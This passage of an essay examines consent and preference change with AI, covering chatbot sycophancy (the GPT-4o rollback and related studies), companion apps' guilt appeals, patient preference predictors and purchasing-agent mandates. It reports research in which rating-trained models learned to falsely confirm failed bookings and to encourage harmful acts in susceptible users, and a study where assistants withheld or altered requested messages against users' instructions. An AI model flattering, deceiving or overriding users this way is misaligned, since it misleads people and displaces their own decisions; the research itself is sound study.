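Kanwal and Tran supplement endorsement with epistemic integrity and bounded influence. Epistemic integrity would exclude a cult that lies to its recruits, but it wouldn't protect Ines from the cakes, since she can acquire a taste for them without believing anything false. Bounded influence compares a person's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline policy, and limits the difference both at each step and in total. A strict limit would prevent the app from converting Ines, but it could also prevent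 an AI teacher from getting her to love opera. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, so an educational system might have to match a human tutor. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where a person's present course involves addiction or violence, because helping may require a large change. Designers must therefore judge which changes are acceptable before they can set the limit.

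A person's endorsement of a changed preference is better evidence when they agreed to the change beforehand. Ines agreed to acquire a taste for opera and was glad afterwards. A recruit who signed up for a weekend of hiking and was converted may also be grateful, but his gratitude is weaker evidence because he did not agree to be converted.

Requiring permission for every change in a person's preferences would be too strict. Children's tastes have to develop before they can consent to much, and adults can't ask in advance for music they have never heard of. A feed that happens to introduce Ines to something new needs no special permission. It is reasonable to require permission when software steers people towards a particular taste, or when a company learns that it profits from such steering and lets it continue.

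## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A company can also change people's judgement by accident, and those people may welcome the change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

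OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In one respect, a rating is better evidence than viewing time of what someone wants, because users give ratings on purpose. The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users expressly tell it. But explicit approval can still be poor evidence of what a person would endorse after thinking about it.

### How ratings became a reward

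ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these ratings entered training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the engineers decide how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on these ratings.

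Suppose Ines tells a chatbot that she walked out of her sister's birthday dinner after a remark about her cooking, and asks whether she was right. The chatbot could say that her sister may be hurt and Ines should ring her, or that Ines did what was right for her. The first answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and the second 0.6, but 50 per cent of users would give a thumbs-up to the first and 90 per cent to the second. The second answer, which flatters Ines, is therefore 0.4 ahead on ratings and 0.2 behind on the older signals, so training starts to reinforce flattery once the ratings have more than half the weight of the older signals.

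OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them without good reason. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

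OpenAI's tests before release missed the fault. The model did well on the standard sets of test questions, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it partly measured how often people pressed thumbs-up, the same signal that had helped to produce the flattery.

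OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some models first on volunteers, who would know they were testing something new, unlike the people in an ordinary A/B test. It did not promise to stop using ratings, which it said were often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". His warning is most convincing for personal advice. A user can try a spreadsheet formula before rating it, but Ines can't find out whether she was fair to her sister by rereading the chatbot's answer.

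### Flattery changes the person who rates it

When Ines presses thumbs-up, she approves of one answer at one moment, without seeing an alternative. When developers collect comparisons to fit the Bradley-Terry model, the judge at least sees another answer. The answer may also change Ines's judgement before she rates it. If it convinces her that she was right to walk out, she will naturally think it was good advice.

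Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common such flattery is and how it affects people. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

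The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what some of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Those who used the flattering chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on judgement were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received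 flattery.

The researchers included no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as agreement, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. We also don't know who was right in the 800 real conflicts, and some participants may have deserved the reassurance. But the flattering chatbot would have endorsed them whether or not they were right, so its agreement gave them no reason to become surer of themselves.

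Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, write that rational persuasion preserves autonomy because the person understands how and why her beliefs have changed. Someone who mistakes flattery for a fair assessment lacks that understanding, even though she can read everything the chatbot says. Her thumbs-up would be sincere, but she would be judging the answer by standards it had just shifted. Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences describes this difficulty.

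### Learning whom to manipulate

Before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulations how strongly training on ratings could affect a model's behaviour. They started with a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, training reinforced the highest-rated answers and discouraged the lowest-rated ones, and the updated model was used in the next round.

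In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

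Few real people would rate a therapist that way, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users open to such manipulation. Users' descriptions of themselves hinted at which ones were susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2 per cent while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did the same when the descriptions no longer marked the susceptible users as gullible.

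An invented example shows why training would favour this. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible. Good advice earns a thumbs-up from 80 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of susceptible ones, while encouragement earns one from 20 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of susceptible ones. A model that gives everyone good advice gets a thumbs-up 79 per cent of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets one about 21 per cent of the time. If the model encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice, its approval rises to 80.2 per cent. The company would probably take the gain of about one percentage point for a small improvement.

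The remedies Williams and colleagues tried did not work reliably. Adding conversations from safety training barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance with a question about whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change in the manipulative models.

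Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose what they would reward, the experiments can't show how often commercial training has this result. They do show that a chatbot can earn a high average rating while seriously harming a few people, as long as those few approve.

### Conversations that may displace a person's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm among real users of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 according to three ways a conversation might displace someone's judgement. The chatbot might support a false belief, or the person might hand over a moral judgement or an action that should express her own values, such as writing to a partner about their relationship.

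The researchers mostly measured only the potential for these outcomes, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or does afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

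In many of the worrying conversations, users asked for what they got. They asked whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or what to say next, and Claude gave confident verdicts on people it knew only from the user's description. Sometimes it wrote a series of romantic messages and said when to send each one, and users appeared to send them word for word.

To find out whether people liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three outcomes were rated thumbs-up more often than average. This is evidence against the assumption that a company would learn of the problem from ratings. It doesn't prove that users want a chatbot to displace their judgement, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

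Some people sent a message that Claude had written, then returned and told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These conversations got a much smaller share of thumbs-up than average, partly because the researchers identified many of them by the user's regret. But the low share also illustrates the weakness of an early rating, because the same person might have pressed thumbs-up when she read the draft and thumbs-down after her partner's reply. People who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of them expressed no regret.

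Developers also don't have to train chatbots directly on ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into displacing the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The chosen answers displaced users' judgement about as often as the original answers did. Careful training of this kind avoids the push towards this behaviour that raw ratings seem to create, but it doesn't correct the behaviour.

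About 60 per cent of the December conversations used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people may behave differently with other companies' chatbots. Among rated conversations, worrying cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had started leaving ratings. Cheng and colleagues' tests included GPT-4o, an even older model. Neither set of figures can replace measurements of the models that companies released later in 2026.

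### Appeals to people who say goodbye

Companion apps offer a simulated friend, partner or confidant, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the companion answered with an emotional appeal. Some of these replies appealed to guilt, with lines such as "You're leaving already?", and others to curiosity, by offering to show a selfie.

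The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

A user who says goodbye has clearly stated that she wants to stop. If the chatbot appeals to her to stay and she types "I told you, I'm going", the app logs another message, and a system that treats messages as signs of engagement will count her protest as interest. The company would learn more from ratings in this case, since people resent such appeals as they happen. Ratings are much less useful for detecting flattery, because people enjoy it. A company that measured both engagement and approval could still miss that a companion chatbot pleases a user every evening but leaves her a little less willing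 to call her sister.

The audit does not establish where the appeals came from. Designers may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them in training. In either case, the company can read what its companions say to people who are leaving, and it could instruct the companions to say goodbye.

### Training for well-being

If users' approval in the moment is the wrong target, developers could train chatbots for later outcomes instead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every provider should offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to choose this mode, and could also choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the matter through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

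Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. If the chatbot repeats it for weeks, it may help her avoid facing the truth, but rating each answer separately would not penalise the repetition. They propose three kinds of training signal that could. The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the person to consider someone else's perspective. A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The most expensive requires the company to follow up with people over time and favour the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

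The main reason for caution comes from Sharma and colleagues, who think that people have to discover their own values, and that a chatbot which substitutes its value judgements for the user's risks disempowering her, even if this is well intended. Williams and colleagues' results add to the worry, because when their manipulative model had to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

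Anderson and colleagues accept that paternalism is a real danger. They reply that users would choose the mode, see a short explanation whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and remain free to overrule it or switch it off. They add that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want auditors to check those too.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Sharma and colleagues also want training to take account of long-term outcomes. They still disagree about whose standard decides that an outcome is good. Suppose a coaching chatbot urges Ines to ring her sister. If she has told it that she wants to stay close to her family, it is holding her to her own aim. If she has said nothing of the kind, and the developer simply knows that people with close families score higher on a questionnaire, it is promoting the developer's view of a good life. Her sister may have insulted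 her for years, and keeping away may be the wiser choice.

A system that minimised regret would count most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs as successes, because they expressed continued belief. Regret has this weakness even though it looks like a more neutral measure, since users set the standard themselves. Kanwal and Tran's condition that people should endorse a change afterwards has the same weakness. A well-being mode would therefore need a separate check on whether the chatbot was telling people the truth, however contented they were.

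Making the mode optional also means that those who would benefit most from a coach may never choose one, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that flattered them. Following up with people requires more information about them. Anderson and colleagues propose that the system watch for signs such as lost sleep or growing dependence, while keeping data collection small and voluntary. It will be hard to do both. The better first step is to make coaching easy to find and base it on goals the user has stated, while training the ordinary mode not to praise people without reason. A chatbot can decline to tell Ines that she was right without deciding for her whether she should ring.

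### Consenting to flattery

Some adults want flattery and know that they are getting it. Imagine that Marek, a recently divorced man, pays for a companion app and chooses a personality described as "always on your side". He knows that it is software and that it will praise him whatever he does. After a day of criticism at work, he finds its praise a relief.

His consent to the praise seems valid. He has the capacity to decide, nobody has threatened him, and he understands what he is permitting. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they defer to someone else, and that this need not be harmful. A ban on warm or admiring companions would deprive people of something valuable. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems have supported isolated people and, in some documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts. Xu, Ji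 and colleagues think a colder chatbot may do harm in a different way, for example to people whose distress comes from others not believing them.

But Marek has agreed to less than the company might suppose. He has allowed the companion to praise him, but not to make him feel guilty when he says goodnight or to confirm a false suspicion that his neighbours are spying on him. If he asks it to be honest about whether he treated his daughter unfairly, he withdraws his permission to be flattered about that. His consent also cannot release the company from anything it owes his daughter.

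Marek may also be unaware of the main risk. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI system had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery affected their judgement just as much. Nobody told the participants that the reply was flattery, so the experiment doesn't show how flattery affects someone like him, who knows he is being flattered. The result is still a reason to doubt that he can enjoy the praise every night and discount it completely. A company aware of this research should tell him that the companion may make him surer of himself in arguments and slower to make peace. Bromwich and Millum's duty of disclosure covers this risk, and if the risk to his relationships is serious, Dougherty would also require him to have some understanding of it.

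A year later, Marek asks the companion before he answers his daughter's messages, and says he has never been happier with it. Xu and colleagues argue that his satisfaction should not reassure anyone, because people can hand over their decisions to a chatbot in steps too small to notice and may be entirely content afterwards. They conclude, "Surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy." They would look instead at how he reaches his decisions, including whether he has real alternatives, whether his reasons are his own and whether he could disagree.

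The argument is right about satisfaction after long use. If 90 per cent of people who still run their own lives say they are satisfied, and so do 90 per cent of those who have let the companion take over, Marek's satisfaction doesn't help us tell which group he is in. But his agreement on the first day is better evidence, because the companion had not yet had a chance to influence him. As with the man who got his family's tattoo, doubts about whether the choice is fully Marek's own don't automatically cancel his permission.

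Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that a system should never treat agreement as authorisation where a person's autonomy is at risk. Taken literally, this would stop Marek from authorising even harmless praise, although he may know what he wants. It also fits badly with their view that systems should take people's descriptions of their situation seriously, and with their objection to labels that let others override those descriptions. A more moderate rule would be to give his agreement less weight the longer the companion has been shaping it, and to look for evidence that would differ between the two groups of satisfied users.

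Marek might be able to explain in his own words why he turned down his daughter's invitation, or he might only repeat what the companion said. He might sometimes reject its advice, and he might still want the same personality after two weeks without it. The company can't learn all of this without prying, but it can ask him from time to time whether he wants to keep the flattering personality, and remind him what that personality may do to his other relationships. The company should ask in a plain message outside the chat, because if the companion asks whether he still wants it on his side, he may say yes to spare its feelings.

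## Predicted and delegated choices: treatment predictors and purchasing agents

Marek asks his companion what to write to his daughter, but he still sends the messages himself. Other systems choose in a person's place. A patient preference predictor estimates which treatment a patient would want when she can no longer say, and a purchasing agent buys or books things for a user. Both may use a person's past to infer what she wants, but only the purchasing agent can check with her.

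### Predicting a patient's choice

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman. Six months after a cardiac arrest damaged her brain, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. The usual standard for such decisions is substituted judgment, which requires the people deciding for S to choose what she would choose if she could.

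According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid for such cases in 2014, though the idea goes back to 2007. Researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses, and record characteristics such as age, education and religion. They would then fit a model that predicts the answers from the characteristics. If most young women with S's background would refuse artificial feeding in her condition, the model would predict that S probably would too.

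Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version. Developers would further train a general language model on text by or about one patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They could repeat the medical text more often in training than her shopping history, so that it counted for more. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have. It might predict that S would want feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

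This personalised version is still a proposal. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that a predictor must also be clinically relevant, for example by helping doctors who have to decide quickly about a patient with a severe brain injury.

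### How often families and models are right

The case for a treatment predictor depends partly on how often families wrongly predict what patients would want. Unconscious patients can't say whether their relatives guessed correctly, so researchers ask conscious patients what they would want in imagined situations and ask their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates were not significantly more accurate if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

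A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much patients differ. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96 per cent were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so the surrogates, who knew the patients, were slightly less accurate than someone who always guessed "yes" would have been (97.5 per cent).

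The first machine-learning predictor did somewhat better than families. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on information that health records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, barely above the 68 per cent from the review. All three models, including the one trained only on demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' own partners. This comparison is more informative than the one with the review because it concerns the same people and the same question.

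None of these was a language model. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Its accuracy was 53 per cent with five examples and 64 per cent with ten, after which it levelled off. This shows that a language model can predict treatment choices from earlier explicit ones, which is much easier than inferring them from old emails.

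Earp and colleagues find more encouragement in a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues rightly suggest that 85 per cent accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the study's figure is a ratio, not the share of answers matched. If people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers, for example, a simulation that scores 85 per cent matches 68 per cent of their answers.

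People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Some may not have a settled preference until they have to think about it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios, and nine revised at least one of their stated preferences. One participant sharply lowered the pain and cost they would accept after a scenario made them see resuscitation as a burden. They were still working out what they wanted, and a model trained on what they had written the year before would have missed the change.

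### The patient's own reasons

Suppose the population model correctly predicts that S would refuse artificial feeding. Some philosophers object that acting on the prediction would still fail to respect her autonomy, because it is based on the answers of other women her age, whereas S would have decided by thinking about her own life. On a strong version of this view, decisions for S should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she would have taken into account herself.

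Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If S had told her husband last month that she would never want a feeding tube, he could report this without knowing why she felt that way, and nobody would accuse him of disrespecting her. This is a good defence of a model that draws on her own statements, but a weaker defence of the population model, because the husband is reporting something S decided and said, and the survey contains nothing from her.

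The personalised predictor was meant to meet this objection, and sometimes it could. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, a predictor supports its answer by citing an email that a man called John wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to be kept alive in such a state. His family can read the email and judge how seriously he meant it. But a model that infers the same preference from John's purchases uses data about him but not his reasons, which makes it more like the population model even though it is personalised.

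The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, warned that a personalised language model could revert to the views most common in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that testing can settle. The tests would need to measure accuracy separately for people with unusual views, for whom personalisation matters most, because a model could score well on average while failing all of them.

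The objection is much weaker when there is no evidence about S as an individual. Without the statistics, her doctors would guess what someone like her would want, which is also a population prediction, but one made with less data. Using the statistics openly seems no less respectful than that. It would be disrespectful, though, to let them outweigh something S had said.

Patients may also care about how others decide for them. Someone might accept the treatment a predictor recommends but hate software reading her messages to choose it. Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, which data it may use and how much weight it should have. They cite a survey in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still prioritised involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. By contrast, a common theme in the interviews for *Surrogate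 Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, even though 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported the idea of predictors.

### Predicted consent and actual consent

Consent is something a person does, so a belief that she would consent cannot replace it. A surgeon who is 99 per cent sure that a patient would agree to have a mole removed during tomorrow's operation still has to ask her. If he removes it without asking, he wrongs her even if his prediction was right.

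When a patient can't answer, a prediction may be the best guide available, but it is not consent. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two elements of substituted judgment: the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity, and the moral claim that people ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the question. The moral claim needs its own defence, for example that acting on the answer respects the values the patient held when she could still decide. In Enoch's terms, a correct prediction can keep her treatment in line with her deepest commitments, but it cannot give her the final say.

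If S had agreed to artificial feeding, she would have released her doctors from their duty not to impose it. If they feed her because of a prediction instead, she hasn't waived that duty. They may have acted reasonably on the evidence, but if she recovers and says she never wanted it, they can't answer that she agreed.

Earp and colleagues widen the gap because they want the predictor to identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led her to refuse it. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped her from agreeing to intravenous drugs. Giving her the drugs once she is unconscious and can't be frightened seems sensible, even though doctors would have had to respect her refusal while she was awake. A system with this aim can therefore recommend treatment that the patient would have validly refused. Somebody also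 has to decide whether a refusal expresses fear or values, and a refusal of blood that comes from a strict religious upbringing would be much harder to classify than one that comes from a fear of needles.

A person can, however, give actual consent to the use of a predictor. If S had signed a form at 25 that let a model trained on her medical records guide her care, she would have authorised a method of deciding, but not any particular treatment. Earp and colleagues take no position on what to do when nobody asked the patient in time. Their options include relying on her relatives' permission, using only public information about her, and not building the model at all.

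### Standing authorisation

Users of purchasing agents also give permission in advance. If Ines tells an agent to reorder coffee whenever she runs out, she gives a standing authorisation rather than consenting to each bag separately. A purchase is permitted only if it falls within the terms of that authorisation. The terms must specify what the agent may buy and for what purpose, how much it may spend, when the permission ends, and how she can withdraw it sooner.

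In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) groups the criteria for valid consent to a software agent under three headings. As a public act, consent must be observable and free from coercion. As a state of mind, it requires mental fitness, attention, an intention to consent, and true beliefs about the relevant facts. As a social practice, it must comply with rules such as age limits, and the party receiving it must not mislead or dominate the person giving it.

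An agent's records contain only the public act, which may not match the user's state of mind. Suppose Ines's child taps "approve" on her phone and the agent orders a drum kit. Singh uses a distinction between wrongdoing, which is harming someone who has not consented, and culpability, which is acting without believing that she has. The company has charged Ines without her consent, but if it had good reason to think she had tapped the button, it is not to blame, though it should still take back the drums.

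Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, represent consent in a form software can track. Each instance of consent records who gives it, who receives it, the terms they agreed, the receiver's stated goal and the action it covers. If any of these changes, the old consent no longer applies. Their main example is a Facebook feature that suggested names for faces in photographs. A user might let Facebook scan a photograph to suggest a name, but her consent would not cover storing biometric data from her face, because that is a different action.

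An instance of consent is always in one of seven states. Suppose Ines asks an agent to buy a train ticket by Friday:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | Ines and the agent are settling the terms |
| Deferred | They could not agree |
| Active | They have agreed, and the agent may buy the ticket |
| Unrealised | Friday passed before the agent bought one |
| Renegotiate | One side withdrew from the agreement |
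| Honoured | The agent bought the ticket and kept to all the terms |
| Violated | The agent broke at least one term |

Time alone does not end an active consent. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a parent who lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep. The permission continues even though the parent is no longer thinking about it. It ends when a condition they agreed on is met or when someone communicates a withdrawal, but not when someone privately changes their mind. This protects an agent that acts before Ines tells it she has changed her mind, but it also means she needs an easy way to tell it.

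Apeiron and colleagues have not yet built the model into a working system or tried it with users. The model marks consent as active once the two parties agree, even if Ines did not understand the terms or feel free to refuse them, so it would also need something like Singh's criteria. "Honoured" is a final state, which suits a single ticket purchase better than a monthly coffee order. The coffee order would need a new instance for each bag, or terms that cover the whole series.

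### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company published in September 2025, puts part of this into practice. It records a user's permission in mandates, digital documents with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later alteration. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows:

1. Ines tells her agent that she wants running shoes.
2. The agent finds a pair, and the shop signs a cart that states the item and the price.
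3. Ines checks the cart on her own device and signs it, which creates a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card company that an agent took part and whether Ines was present.

If she will be absent, she instead signs an intent mandate beforehand. The mandate might let the agent buy two concert tickets for up to €90 each when they go on sale, and expire at the end of the week. The agent can then complete the purchase without her if the offer meets her conditions.

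More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the protocol at its launch. In January 2026 Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a broader, compatible standard for shopping through agents. Both are open specifications, so what a user can do with them depends on whether her shop and payment company have adopted them.

Mandates handle scope, limits and expiry well, because a shop or card company can compare a purchase with the signed terms. Withdrawal is harder to handle, because a signature still passes verification after Ines changes her mind. Cancelling a mandate therefore works only if someone checks for cancellations before taking her money. The signature is good evidence that she approved the cart, but no evidence that she read it.

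Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the logs needed to trace an agent's mistakes can themselves become a form of surveillance. They suggest limiting who can see these logs and keeping routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. They also argue that a human supervisor needs the power to intervene and enough information to know when. A user who sees only the receipt learns about the purchase too late to stop it.

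### When history overrides an instruction

An agent that remembers its user can serve her better, but it may also give too much weight to her past. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that go against a user's present instruction, without her permission, because of what they have learned about her over time. This is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user expresses now.

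Yang first had six language models each hold a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to give Alex the job back. The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four, and in most of the others it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation was the reason they sometimes didn't. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies and softer wording.

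The models sometimes changed the decision. In another test, a founder talked through plans to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked the model for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the listing.

Yang then examined what people do with such a document. In an imaginary scenario, 360 participants invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, they all chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, it wrote the letter they wanted, and 53 sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. In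 this group, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation after asking for a correction, and eight sent nothing.

Participants who received the wrong letter did not rate the assistant as more inclined to question their decision than those who received the right one. Of the 45 who received the wrong letter, 34 later said that they wanted to suspend the investment. This does not necessarily excuse the assistant, because Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, which may have changed their minds. In the group that got the right letter, 26 of 60 also ended up favouring suspension, so some of the 34 might have changed their minds even with the right letter. The assistant's failure is clearest for the other 11, who sent a suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel.

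Three-quarters of the participants approved a letter that did the opposite of what they had just requested, or at least something importantly different. The experiment didn't involve purchases, and nobody lost real money. A wrong booking may also be easier to notice than a wrong phrase, since the receipt shows the flight. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a tap on "approve" as proof of what the user decided.

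Asking first also has a drawback. When the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view before it went ahead, 61 per cent sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when it just complied. Yang concludes that agents should ask such questions only when the stakes of a decision justify the interruption.

Users can also ask an agent to hold them to an earlier decision. One of the public reports that Yang collected came from a programmer who was trying to learn and had told an assistant never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was following a rule the programmer had set rather than acting on a theory about the programmer. But it should stop enforcing the rule if the programmer explicitly cancels it, just as a research participant may leave a study she promised to finish.

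### A user who stops buying the cheapest fare

Suppose Ines has booked 20 flights through an agent and taken the cheapest fare every time. Her standing authorisation lets it spend up to €150 per flight until the end of the year. She now writes, "Book me a direct flight to Lisbon on Friday morning, even if it costs more." The cheapest ticket costs €79 with a change in Madrid, and a direct flight costs €128.

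A model trained on her 20 bookings would predict she will choose the €79 ticket. Those bookings don't show why she chose as she did. She may hate spending money on flights, or she may never before have had to arrive rested. But the agent doesn't need to know which is true, because she has told it what she wants this time.

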